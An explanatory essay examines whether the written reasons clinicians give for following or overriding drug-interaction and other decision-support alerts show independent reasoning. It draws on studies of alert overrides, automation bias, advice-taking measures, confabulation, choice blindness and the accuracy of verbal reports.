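# Do written reasons for following or overriding machine advice show independent reasoning?

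## Machine advice, written reasons and what independence means

Many professionals get a machine's recommendation before they make a decision. For example, a prescribing system may flag two drugs that interact badly, or a statistical model may propose a dose. The professional can follow the recommendation or override it by going against it, and many workplaces require them to record why. This record is a written reason, which is coded if the person picks it from a list and free text if they type it. Managers and researchers often treat written reasons as evidence that somebody thought about the case. How strong that evidence is depends on what a written reason can record, and hospital prescribing illustrates the difficulty.

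### One override and its record

Suppose a doctor orders a sulphonamide antibiotic for a patient who already takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The combination can cause bleeding, so an alert appears before the order goes through. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied such alerts in 36 American primary care practices, where this pairing was among the ten that prescribers overrode most often. Level 1 alerts, for life-threatening interactions, forced the prescriber to discontinue the interacting drug. Level 3 alerts did not interrupt the prescriber. At level 2, for interactions likely to cause serious injury, the prescriber could cancel the order or override the alert by giving a coded reason. The prescriber could state that she would monitor the patient or adjust the dose, that the patient had already tolerated the combination,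 or that no reasonable alternative existed. She could also choose "Other" and type an explanation.

The doctor picks "Will monitor as recommended" and the order goes through. A later reader can tell from the record that the alert appeared, that she kept the order, and that she clicked one of five options, but not whether she read the alert, had already thought about bleeding, or means to order the blood test. She may have clicked whatever would close the window. Slight and colleagues suspect that some prescribers chose a reason at random in order to proceed. It is also odd to call this option a reason, because it names something the doctor will do later and doesn't explain why this antibiotic is worth the risk. Doctors did the monitoring in only about a third of the cases the researchers followed up.

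A promise to monitor is a common reason for overriding alerts. Prescribers gave it as their only reason for 218 of the 496 overrides in the sample, which Slight and colleagues drew from the people who overrode most. At another hospital, described in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, it was again the most common reason, at 33.0%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, lists it among the usual reasons for overriding interaction alerts. Some of that agreement probably comes from the menus of reasons, since doctors who see similar options can only choose similar reasons.

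A coded reason takes one click and is easy to count, but whoever designed the list chose its wording. Free text lets people give details specific to the case. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined an alert that recommended blood-pressure treatment for patients with chronic kidney disease. Its designers relied on accountability, the expectation of having to justify a decision to someone else, so they required an "accountable justification" from any doctor who overrode the alert. The typed comments ranged from "x", which gives no reason, to "angioedema to ACE!", which records a dangerous swelling reaction to the recommended class of drug.

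*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that prescribers in two Saudi hospitals typed something in fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and that 68% of those entries were meaningless characters such as "x". The most common menu choice, at 43.3% of overridden alerts, was "physician approved override", which only restates that a physician overrode the alert. Missing free text is also weak evidence that a prescriber lacked good reasons, because it "may conceal good clinical reasoning", as Slight and colleagues put it.

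### Automation bias and its two errors

The demand for written reasons comes from a worry about automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's cue or recommendation in place of finding and weighing evidence oneself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it as over-reliance on an automated system and follow the usual division into two errors. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not report it. For example, a doctor commits a commission error by stopping a drug the patient needs because of a mistaken drug-interaction alert, and an omission error by missing a dangerous interaction that triggered no alert because it was absent from the system's database.

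The written reasons hospitals collect capture little of either kind of error. An omission error involves no alert, so nothing prompts the doctor to explain herself. Commission errors mostly go unexplained too, because both American systems required a reason only for an override. A doctor who cancelled her order or accepted the recommended drug gave none. Samal and colleagues found four cases in which doctors had apparently placed and signed an order by mistake. In one, the patient noticed losartan, a blood-pressure drug, on a medication list and wrote in to report never having taken it. Hospital archives therefore contain few reasons for agreeing with machines, even though automation bias is mainly a fault of doing so.

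### Three questions about a stated reason

Written reasons raise three separate questions: whether the person deliberated, whether the stated reason drove the decision, and whether the reason was the person's own or the machine's. It is easy to treat an answer to one as an answer to another. Samal and colleagues do this when they take the most popular coded reasons, such as "will review chart", to suggest that the doctors "read and understood the recommendation". The doctors may have done so, but the alert appeared the moment they opened the chart, and one typed "Never met him yet." At that point "will review chart" was true of nearly everyone, including those who had read nothing.

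The warfarin case shows that the answers can differ. Suppose the doctor thinks hard about the bleeding risk and goes ahead because the patient is allergic to the obvious alternatives. The menu has no option for allergy, so she selects the promise to monitor. She deliberated, but the reason she recorded is not why she went ahead. She knows this and would say so if a colleague asked.

Confabulation means sincerely giving a reason that did not produce the decision. Suppose the prescriber kept the order because she was running late and always prescribes this antibiotic, but an hour later she honestly believes she had a monitoring plan in mind from the start. She is not lying, but her explanation of the decision is false. Professionals' honesty is therefore little evidence that the reasons they write down produced their decisions.

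Now suppose instead that the alert gives her the idea. She reads the advice to monitor, judges that a blood test will make the combination safe enough, and proceeds on that basis. The stated reason did drive her decision, and she may have thought about it carefully, but it came from the machine, down to the words "as recommended". A person can borrow a reason and still judge it for herself, as people do when they take good advice from a colleague, but the borrowed wording doesn't show that she did.

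### Independence is not disagreement

For these records, independent reasoning means that the person's own assessment of the evidence made a difference, so that different evidence could have led to a different decision even with the same advice. For example, the doctor might have seen the same alert for a patient whose last blood test showed dangerously slow clotting. Her own assessment made some difference if she would then have chosen another antibiotic, but none if she would have clicked through the alert anyway, whatever she entered in the box.

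A doctor who obeys the alert can pass this test. She may know that her pharmacology is rusty and that specialists reviewed the database. She checks whether anything unusual about the patient would outweigh the warning, finds nothing, and cancels the order, which she would have kept if she had found something. Her decision to defer is sensible and based on her own assessment.

Overriding, meanwhile, can be pure routine. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, analysed 66,049 appearances of an alert about urinary catheters left in too long. The 1,152 physicians dismissed 91.2% of them, and dismissed 72.5% in under three seconds. Average handling time fell from 5.90 seconds at a physician's first exposure to 2.43 at the sixtieth. The researchers modelled habit strength, *H*, with a simple learning rule:

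*H*(next) = *H* + α(*a* − *H*)

Here *a* is 1 if the physician dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets the speed of learning. With α at 0.1, a physician who starts from zero has a habit strength of 0.10 after one dismissal and 0.19 after two. Higher habit strength was associated with higher odds of dismissing the next alert.

These figures include repeat alerts, because the alert came back every time a physician opened the record until somebody acted on it. A physician saw it about eight times per patient on average, so some quick dismissals must have concerned a matter the physician had already settled. Physicians could also dismiss the alert without giving a reason, so the data record disregard and are not direct evidence about written justifications. But physicians dismissed about 13% of the alerts within one second, which is hardly enough time to read one, and a menu of reasons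 would not obviously have made them think about the alert.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, the act of adopting advice. It defines appropriate reliance as adopting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. A high rate of agreement with the machine doesn't distinguish people it persuaded from people who had already reached the same answer, so in 20 of the experiments participants made their own decision before they saw the advice. But even appropriate reliance depends only on whether the person was right to accept or reject the advice, so someone who dismisses every alert out of habit will score well on days when the alerts are wrong.

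A recorded override does not show that the advice had no effect. In the kidney-disease trial, doctors overrode most of the alerts, yet 49.9% of patients whose doctors saw the alerts got an order in line with the recommendation, compared with 34.6% of patients in the comparison group. Some doctors seem to have dismissed the alert and then done roughly what it recommended.

### Four kinds of claim

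A written reason can contain four kinds of claim, and each kind needs different evidence, so asking whether the reason is true is too coarse.

Some reasons state a fact about the case, such as the patient's prior tolerance of the drug combination or "Does not have CKD" (chronic kidney disease). The patient's record can often confirm these facts. For prior tolerance, Slight and colleagues required that five half-lives of the more recently started drug had passed (a half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of the drug). But a fact can be true of the patient even if the doctor didn't think of it when deciding.

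In other written reasons, the person claims to have checked something. "Physician reviewed drug interaction" was an option on the Saudi menu. Verifying such a claim requires a record of the checking itself, such as a video, a log of the screens the person opened or an observer's notes, because the patient's condition doesn't show whether the check took place. For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) placed observers with nine emergency physicians in training for 180 patient encounters. Observation or audio corroborated 38.5% of the groups of symptom questions that the physicians had documented and 53.2% of the body systems they had documented examining. The researchers warn that some notes may be inaccurate and call for further work. Asking people afterwards is a poor substitute for such records, because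 pilots in a flight simulator have remembered engine-fire cues that never appeared.

When a doctor overrides an alert and writes "will monitor", later orders give some evidence of whether she meant it. Slight and colleagues set a deadline for each test: three days for methotrexate, three weeks for the clotting test that warfarin requires, and twelve weeks for lithium. A missed deadline may mean that the doctor never intended to order the test, but she may also have forgotten, or the patient may have had it done elsewhere. A test done on time shows that she did what she wrote, but it doesn't show that she overrode the alert because she planned to monitor the patient.

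Claims about how the advice affected a decision, such as "I would have given this dose anyway" or "the alert changed my mind", are the hardest to confirm. The patient's chart usually can't confirm them, because it describes the patient. A judgment recorded before the advice appeared is more useful. In the simulation behind *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians prescribed first and then saw an AI system's suggestion, and they changed the prescription in 105 of 228 trials. Drug-interaction alerts happen to create a similar record, because the doctor has already placed an order when the alert appears. The kidney-disease alert, however, appeared before the doctor had decided anything. Researchers can compare doctors who saw an alert like that with doctors who did not, but the comparison gives an average effect and cannot confirm any one doctor's account.

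A single note often mixes claims that other records can confirm with claims they can't. One doctor in the kidney-disease trial gave a history of high potassium on this class of drug as the reason for starting at 5 mg and monitoring carefully. Laboratory results can confirm the high potassium, and later orders can confirm the monitoring. Neither source can show whether the history led to the doctor's decision, which is what a reader most wants to verify.

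### Measuring how far advice moved a judgment

Where the decision is a number, there is a standard measure of the part the advice played:

**Influence of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)**

*Probing the Hypersalience Hypothesis* calls this ratio the most common way to calculate how far a person integrates advice. Suppose a doctor would give a patient intravenous fluid at 100 ml/h, a model recommends 200, and she settles on 150. She has moved 50 of the 100 ml/h between her figure and the model's, so the influence is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 100 and 1 if she had adopted the model's figure.

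The measure is informative because it includes the initial estimate. If two doctors both finish at 190 ml/h, close to the recommended 200, but one began at 100 and the other at 190, the influence was 0.9 on the first and 0 on the second. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) added the measure to its experiments because a final answer near the model's does not show whether the person moved towards it.

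The ratio has no value when the advice equals the initial estimate, so *Belief Revision and Delusions* excluded the 2.33% of answers where this happened. People occasionally overshoot the advice, which gives a figure above 1; *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* follows common practice and resets such figures to 1. That study also uses absolute differences, which make a move away from the advice look like a move toward it. For example, a doctor who reacts to the advice by cutting her rate from 100 to 80 scores −0.2 on the formula above but +0.2 on the absolute version.

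A high value does not by itself show a failure to think. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, clinicians estimated how likely patients with advanced cancer were to die soon. The average influence of advice was 0.44 when it came from an algorithm and 0.31 when it came from another clinician. Whether 0.44 is too much depends on how accurate the algorithm is compared with the clinicians, which the ratio does not measure. People can have good grounds for relying on a source. Participants in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) valued accurate advisers more highly even when nobody told them which answers had been correct.

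The doctor who goes from 100 to 200 ml/h may be acting on long experience of the model. Or she may have rechecked the chart because the figure surprised her, found a low urine output she had overlooked, and made 200 her own best estimate. In both cases the influence is 1. A colleague who always chooses the midpoint between their own dose and the recommendation, without considering the patient, scores 0.5, which looks moderate. One could tell these doctors apart only by keeping the recommendation at 200, changing the patient, and seeing whose dose changed.

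## The case that reasons are composed after the decision

Many psychologists think people have no direct access to many of the causes of their judgments. When asked why they made a decision, people work out a plausible answer from general beliefs about what makes people act, much as an onlooker would. Because they don't notice themselves doing this, the answer feels like a memory. Readers of a written reason usually assume that the writer looked back at her decision and reported what she found. If these psychologists are right, the reason a doctor writes in a hospital record is instead her theory about her own decision. The theory may be correct, but she has no special authority for it, and when it is wrong she is confabulating.

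### Hidden causes and plausible theories

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the classic version of this argument in *Telling More Than We Can Know* and supported it with a series of small experiments. In one, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some may have denied it to avoid looking foolish.

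Embarrassment explains less of the results of Nisbett and Wilson's word experiment. Eighty-one students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as one asking them to name a detergent. The researchers had picked eight pairs to bring particular answers to mind. "Ocean-moon", for example, was meant to prompt the brand Tide. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of those answers, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered almost all the pairs but hardly ever mentioned them as a reason, instead saying things like "My mother uses Tide". When the researchers asked directly, about a third accepted that the pairs had probably influenced them, but these reports had little to do with the actual effects. Nobody reported an influence on some answers, while for at least one answer, more than twice as many students reported an influence as the pairs had probably affected.

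If people can't observe the cause, they may draw their explanations from general theories. The best evidence for this is a study in which 152 students read a distressing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some of them without its description of a baby's messy crib. Removing the description made no detectable difference to how strongly the scene affected students, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the effects that the others reported, so reading it gave no advantage over guessing.

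*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) disputes the use of such agreement between participants and onlookers as evidence. Agreement alone proves little, because a person with perfect insight would also agree with onlookers whenever the onlookers were right, but here both groups were wrong in the same direction. The paper's other objection, that participants may have responded to what the experimenter seemed to expect, is harder to dismiss, because asking a student how a paragraph affected her implies that it did.

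A 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, is part of the evidence that false explanations feel like memories. High-school students gave their opinions on busing pupils for racial integration. A week or two later they discussed it with others who shared their view and with one student whom the researchers had prepared to argue against it. Most of those who had favoured busing ended up opposed. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original answers and warned that they would check. The students who had favoured busing now recalled, on average, having opposed it, and nobody said the discussion had changed their mind. A doctor who writes "I would have given this dose anyway" could be making the same mistake without realising that her view had changed.

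### Swapped photographs

The stocking and word experiments compare groups, so they can't show that any one person's reason was false. In 2005 Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to catch individuals giving reasons that could not be right. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some of the choices, they handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. With three of the 15 pairs, they used a double-card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. *'This Is the Person You Selected'* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014) reports that people failed to notice the swap at the time on 308 of 354 such trials, or 87%. Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, people caught no more than 27% of the swaps.

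Johansson and colleagues used the term "choice blindness" for people's failure to notice that the face they chose had been swapped for another. People then explained choices they had not made, often in the past tense, as if remembering them. One said they had chosen the woman because she smiled, another because she had dark hair. If only the substituted face had the feature a person cited, that feature cannot have caused the original choice.

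In 2006 the same group compared people's explanations of swapped and genuine choices and found no significant difference in how specific, emotional or uncertain they were. A reader could not have used those qualities to pick out the invented reasons, which is a problem for anyone who judges override comments by how detailed and confident they sound.

Sagana and colleagues describe a similar failure at a police line-up, where more is at stake than in judging a stranger's attractiveness. A witness said "I think it's number six." The administrator wrote down number seven, the suspect, and read the statement back. Neither the witness nor the solicitor present objected, and the error was discovered only on appeal two years later.

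### What makes people notice

Later studies often found much higher detection rates. Sagana and colleagues had 34 people watch four short films of minor crimes and, after each, pick the most sympathetic actor and justify the choice. After the last film, the computer displayed an actor they had not picked. 73.5% noticed at once, and only seven people never noticed. Many participants seem to have chosen by role, and siding with the victim is easy to remember. In further experiments, people picked out faces from the films. They missed 32–35% of the swaps when shown the false choice immediately, but 68% when shown it 48 hours later.

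Forgetting does not fully explain why people justify choices they did not make, although the effect of delay suggests it. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014) tested the role of memory using typed reasons. Its 88 participants rated how sympathetic 20 faces looked on a ten-point scale and wrote justifications for ten of the ratings. The researchers had secretly moved three of those ten by three points, so that a 4 became a 7, for example. Participants noticed 40.5% of the changes. Later, after learning that some ratings were false, they recalled the original exactly for 42.7% of the changes they had missed and 52.3% of those they had caught, a difference that could be chance. They gave the false rating as their own in fewer than 3% of cases, although their recollections drifted slightly towards it. Many participants had therefore justified a false rating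 even though they could still recall their own.

*The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024) reviews about 60 studies of choice blindness. Swaps are harder to catch when the options are alike or unfamiliar and when the original preference was weak. People's pupils widen when they report a swap but hardly react to the ones they miss, which suggests that they aren't noticing those swaps and keeping quiet out of politeness. In Vogel's own online experiment, released as a preprint, people missed 58% of swaps when they knew nothing about them and 24% when they had been told to look out for them.

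Vogel attributes these results to two processes. People automatically monitor whether an outcome matches what they intended, and they also judge whether to believe a mismatch. The more trials without a swap people saw before the first swap, the less likely they were to notice it, presumably because they had learned to trust the display. In another of Vogel's experiments, participants dragged a cursor to the face they preferred. The program sometimes forced the cursor to the other face but then displayed the one they had wanted. Participants rejected the displayed face on 59% of those trials, and they seem to have inferred their choice from where the cursor went.

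A doctor who rereads her own note weeks later should find errors in it hard to spot, because of the long delay and her trust in the record. But she probably knows the patient and the drugs better than participants knew the faces, which should help.

### How a conclusion changes the evidence

Doctors write their reasons about the patient they actually saw, and they usually cite real findings. But their interpretation of a finding can change as they form a decision. In *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation*, Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney (2009) gave 84 family physicians the same simulated patient, a 60-year-old man whose chest pain had begun while he was lifting a washing machine. He thought he had pulled a muscle. Physicians who asked further questions learned that the pain came on in the garden, eased with rest and was getting worse,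 all of which can point to heart disease. Forty-seven physicians diagnosed only a muscular problem, and 45 of them sent him home with painkillers.

The researchers then replayed the consultation to 52 of the physicians and asked what they had inferred from each answer. The table shows how many of those who had asked about each finding took it as a sign of heart disease.

| Finding | Physicians who suspected the heart | Physicians who diagnosed only a muscular problem |
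|---|---|---|
| Pain when gardening | 14 of 19 | 2 of 22 |
| Pain eases with rest | 12 of 15 | 3 of 13 |
| Pain getting worse | 9 of 10 | 2 of 12 |
| Pain spreads to right arm | 6 of 16 | 1 of 24 |

One physician who diagnosed a pulled muscle said torn muscles can get worse before they get better. Another physician, who suspected a heart problem, thought the worsening was inconsistent with a pulled muscle.

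Kostopoulou and colleagues call this coherence-based reasoning. Some evidence suggests a conclusion, and as the person comes to favor that conclusion, it changes how they interpret the rest of the evidence. The washing machine suggests a muscle injury, so the physician attributes the pain in the garden to using the injured muscle and the relief to resting it. When she hears that the pain is getting worse, she takes it as a sign that the man keeps aggravating the injury. If she then cited all these findings in a note, she would be honest, and they would look like separate reasons for the diagnosis, but much of their apparent support would have come from the diagnosis itself.

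The study can't establish which came first. Perhaps some physicians never thought of gardening as exertion and so diagnosed a muscle injury. The interviews also took place after the diagnosis, and Kostopoulou and colleagues accept that physicians may have been reconstructing or justifying their thinking. They summarise a legal experiment by Simon and colleagues (2004) that gives better evidence about the direction of influence. Participants rated evidence in unrelated stories, then read a legal case containing the same evidence and a DNA result, which pointed to guilt in some versions of the case and innocence in others. After participants gave a verdict, their ratings of the other evidence had shifted to match it, although a DNA result has no bearing on whether an eyewitness is reliable. In an earlier experiment, the ratings shifted when people had only memorised a case, before anyone asked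 them for a verdict.

That earlier result complicates the claim that reasons come after the decision. If people reinterpret the evidence before they decide, reasons based on it can help produce the decision. A physician may be right that the gardening pain helped persuade her, yet not know that she would have interpreted it differently if she had first suspected a heart problem. A machine's recommendation could plausibly have the same effect as the DNA result if it arrived early, though none of these experiments included machine advice. The danger for independent reasoning is that people can interpret findings to fit a diagnosis they already favour, even when those findings should have overturned it.

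### From sometimes wrong to usually wrong

These experiments show that people can sincerely give false reasons, fluently and in detail, but the evidence that most reasons are false is weak.

Nisbett and Wilson chose their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them, though they add that they were poor at predicting which influences would matter. The four pairs of stockings were identical, so shoppers had no difference in quality to report. When a doctor sees a bleeding warning, by contrast, the danger is an obvious and plausible cause of what she does next. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report such causes accurately, but they would say the doctor is accurate because her theory about herself happens to be correct. If so, a reader would learn little from her note that a colleague could not have guessed.

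The word experiment is also fairly weak evidence that stated reasons are false. Without the word pairs, 10% of students gave the target answers, and with them 20% did. So about half of those who gave a target answer after memorising the pairs would probably have given it anyway, and for them "My mother uses Tide" may be the whole explanation. The pairs may have tipped the rest towards a brand they already knew from home. Nisbett and Wilson allow that the influences they studied may have been necessary for a response without being sufficient. In that case, many of the stated reasons were incomplete rather than false.

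The 87% figure from the photograph experiment is the rate at which people accepted a false report of what they had chosen. Nobody knows how often their explanations of the unswapped choices were wrong. Those explanations resembled the ones people gave for the swapped choices, which could mean that people invent all their reasons, or only that their invented reasons sound like their accurate ones.

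To estimate how often ordinary reasons are wrong, researchers have to compare them with what actually drives the decisions. Vogel cites work from 1971 in which 13 professional stockbrokers stated how much weight they gave to different factors when selecting stocks. Their stated weights correlated at only 0.34 with the weights inferred from their judgments. But Vogel also notes that people have sometimes done very well at such tasks, so the accuracy of stated reasons evidently depends on the conditions.

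### Whether choice blindness shows self-ignorance

Some philosophers read the photograph experiment differently. They suggest that a person may really change her mind after a swap. She believes she chose this face, comes to prefer it, and then gives her actual reasons for preferring it. She doesn't know that her preference has changed, or why, but she is right about what she prefers now.

Some evidence supports this. When people in the face experiments saw the same pair again, they tended to choose the face they had just defended. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) misled people about their own answers to political questions and found that their attitudes were still changed a week later. The change was larger among people who had to give reasons for the false answer than among those who only acknowledged it. The experiment with typed ratings fits less well, because hardly anyone adopted the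 false rating. However, it asked people what they remembered rather than what they now thought.

This defence of self-knowledge is little help to someone reading a hospital record. If giving reasons can strengthen an attitude a person did not originally hold, a doctor who has to justify an override may come to believe sincerely in a reason she did not have when she placed the order. Her note would be poor evidence of how she decided, even if it were a fair guide to what she thinks now and perhaps to what she will do next.

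*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends the shoppers who chose between identical stockings. It argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and introspection with reasoning or looking back. On this view, a shopper might know that she compared the pairs, thought the last one felt finer and took it, and be unaware only that its position had made it feel finer. The defence applies less often to written reasons, because they usually do involve looking back. Even where it succeeds, a doctor could truthfully report that the bleeding risk had seemed manageable without knowing that the alert's advice to monitor had made it seem so.

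## The case that people can report their reasons accurately under the right conditions

Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can usually report what they were attending to during a task if someone asks soon enough and asks for the thoughts themselves. Reports go wrong when people are asked about something they never attended to, because they then have to infer an answer. For example, a shopper who can't say why one pair of stockings seemed finer could probably say how she worked out whether she could afford them.

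### What people can report

In this theory, whatever a person attends to enters short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items, and she can put it into words directly from there. Some of it also reaches long-term memory, but storing a new item takes eight to ten seconds of processing, and she may not be able to recall it later. Many mental steps, such as those used to recognise a face, never enter short-term memory, so she can't report them however honest she is.

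Mental arithmetic shows when people can report how they reached an answer. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 may work out that 7 × 45 is 315, remember that figure while she works out that 10 × 45 is 450, and add the two to get 765. She can report the 315 because she had to keep it in mind. But if someone asks how she knew that 3 + 4 is 7, she can only give the answer, because she retrieved it in one step.

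With practice, people do more and more of a task's steps automatically, as most adults do 3 + 4, so a novice may be able to report steps that an expert can't. In a hospital, a student who works through a drug interaction rule by rule can report those steps, while a consultant who sees at a glance that the dose is wrong may have only her conclusion to report. If she has to give a reason on a form, she may well write down the textbook rule, whether or not she used it.

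Ericsson and Simon found only one study claiming that reports given during a task contradict behaviour. In that 1962 experiment, people sorted illustrated cards into two piles and stated the rule they were following. They put about 72% of the cards in the correct pile but stated a suitable rule on only 48.4% of trials, as if they knew more than they could say. Dulany and O'Connell replied in 1963 that a person with no idea of the rule still picks the correct pile half the time. If *k* is the share of trials on which people really knew the answer, then:

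0.718 = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* = 0.436

That is close to 48.4%. Dulany and O'Connell also found that people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But these people announced a simple rule and then applied it, which is much easier than explaining a prescription.

Even accurate reports can leave a lot out. In another experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, people learning a concept wrote down their rule for recognising examples of it and then sorted a set of items. A week later they sorted the items again from their own notes, and strangers sorted them from the same notes. The writers' second sorting matched the strangers' sorting more closely than it matched their own first one. They had evidently known things that they didn't write down and couldn't recover from their notes a week later.

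### Reasons typed seconds, minutes or a day later

Ericsson and Simon wrote about laboratory tasks, but their theory has fairly definite implications for hospital records. Suppose a doctor sees the warfarin alert, thinks "his last clotting test was fine and I'm seeing him on Thursday", and decides to override. If a text box opens at once, the thought may still be in her short-term memory and she can type it. Even then, she could lose it by reading a menu of reasons, because a shift of attention can clear short-term memory within seconds.

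After ten minutes and another patient, she depends on whatever reached long-term memory. Opening the chart may remind her of the clotting test. She may also see a reassuring result that she never considered, and could mistake it for part of her original thinking. If she has dealt with several similar alerts that morning, the theory predicts that she will sometimes recall her thoughts about the wrong patient.

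A doctor can still recover some of her reasoning the next day if she makes the effort. But Ericsson and Simon doubt that people make this effort unless someone explicitly asks them to recall what they thought, especially when they have an easier way to answer. A doctor always has an easier way, because she can describe what a sensible doctor would have been thinking.

People can report little about very fast decisions, however soon they are asked. Short-term memory registers only steps of thought that last at least a second or two, so the physicians who dismissed catheter alerts within one second would have had almost nothing to report about the dismissal itself.

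People give concurrent reports during a task and retrospective reports afterwards. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that concurrent reports contained more separate statements than retrospective ones and revealed more of the steps towards a decision. This fits the theory, although a report with more statements is not necessarily more accurate. Written reasons are nearly always retrospective, if only by a few seconds.

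### Asking why and asking what

People who think aloud without being told to give reasons generally don't give any. So a doctor who has to enter her reason for overriding an alert may not have thought of one at the time, in which case she has to construct it. If she is asked what she was thinking instead, she might at least remember it.

Leading questions give weaker evidence of what someone was thinking than open questions do. Ericsson and Simon compare three ways of learning whether someone used a particular subgoal to solve a problem, and their comparison also applies to medicine. A doctor who answers yes to "Did you consider his kidney function?" may be agreeing without remembering anything. Her answer is better evidence if she names his kidney function when asked which test results she considered, and better still if she mentions it when asked only what went through her mind. A menu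 of override reasons is close to the leading question, and if none of the options matched what she was thinking, the record can't show it.

Questions about particular events also work better than general ones. Researchers asked pilots returning from combat to recall a time when they had felt acutely disoriented and describe what they had seen, heard or felt. If the researchers had asked what usually disorients pilots, they would have collected the pilots' theories about disorientation.

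Free text lets people give their own reasons instead of choosing from a menu, but they may censor what they write. A 1972 study of a creativity test found that people gave markedly different answers in writing and in speech, and it linked writing to self-censorship. Doctors have more reason than those participants to censor themselves, because a lawyer may later read what they type into a record.

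Ericsson and Simon use the same points to answer Nisbett and Wilson. The students who said how a messy crib had affected their reaction to a story had read only one version of the story, so they had no memory of the difference and could only theorise. Other questions came too late, or contained enough information for people to guess an answer. In one of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson relied on, some people did mention the experimenter's hint towards solving a puzzle with a pendulum. Those who said the solution came to them in a single step did not mention it, but everyone who described more than one step did.

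The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan, and often the intermediate results of their thinking, but deny that people can observe the processes that produce those results.

Ericsson and Simon's reply makes their theory hard to test. If they take every false report as evidence that the person hadn't attended to the real cause, no false report can count against the theory. They admit that the disputed studies contain little evidence about what people attended to, and that they can only speculate until somebody measures it. Someone reading a hospital note has the same difficulty, because the note is usually the only evidence of what the doctor had in mind.

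### Comparing stated weights with actual decisions

Self-insight studies avoid some of this difficulty by checking what people say against what they do over many cases. The researchers vary several cues, such as a patient's age and the severity of an infection, and record the person's decisions. They then fit a model like this one:

**score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ**

Each *x* is a cue and each *w* is the weight the person seems to give it. The researchers find the weights that best predict her decisions. She then states the weights she thinks she used, and the researchers correlate the two sets.

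For example, suppose a doctor's decisions imply weights of 0.5 for the severity of the infection, 0.4 for bleeding history and 0.1 for age. If she reports weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the correlation between the two sets is 0.92, which indicates good self-insight. If she reports 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, it is −0.99. The method works only if the cues vary separately. If the sickest patients were always the oldest, no model could be used to separate the effect of severity on her decisions from the effect of age.

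The model also has to resemble the way the person decides. Someone who goes by the most important cue alone may describe this accurately, yet appear to lack insight if the researchers assume that she weighed every cue. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) argues that studies from the 1970s and 1980s made this mistake. The criticism may apply to the 1971 study of stockbrokers.

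Participants in studies by Morris and colleagues each made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes, then reported the weights and method they had used. In two studies the options were imaginary rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third they were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. Morris and colleagues allowed for seven methods, full weighing and six built from three common shortcuts, and found that only 40% of participants used full weighing.

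The average correlation between stated and modelled weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of those choosing homes had an easy task because they used a single attribute and only had to name it. Without the single-attribute participants, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. People reported their method less reliably. Those who used a given shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as those who didn't.

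Farber (2026) found that people had much less insight into their food choices. He gave 471 people 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that mattered most in their choices, compared with about 11% expected by chance. The work is a student thesis, and 27 choices are few for estimating nine weights, so some of the mismatch may be estimation error. The result is still a reason not to assume that findings about renting a home apply to every decision.

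How accurately people report their reasons may depend partly on how firm a basis they had for the decision. *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* links confident confabulation to decisions that had a weak basis. That would fit the finding that people more often fail to notice swapped photographs when their original preference was weak.

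### Insight or shared theory

The weights doctors say they give to different factors could match the weights modelled from their decisions without any introspection, because doctors learn from similar textbooks. Nearly all of them would say that a history of bleeding matters for a patient on warfarin, and nearly all would act on it, even if they had no insight into their own thinking.

Morris and colleagues tested whether observers could identify participants' weights and methods as accurately as the participants could report them. Each observer saw all the choices one participant had made and was paid for accuracy. The participants' own reports were more accurate, so they knew something about their decisions that the observers couldn't get from common knowledge or from seeing the choices.

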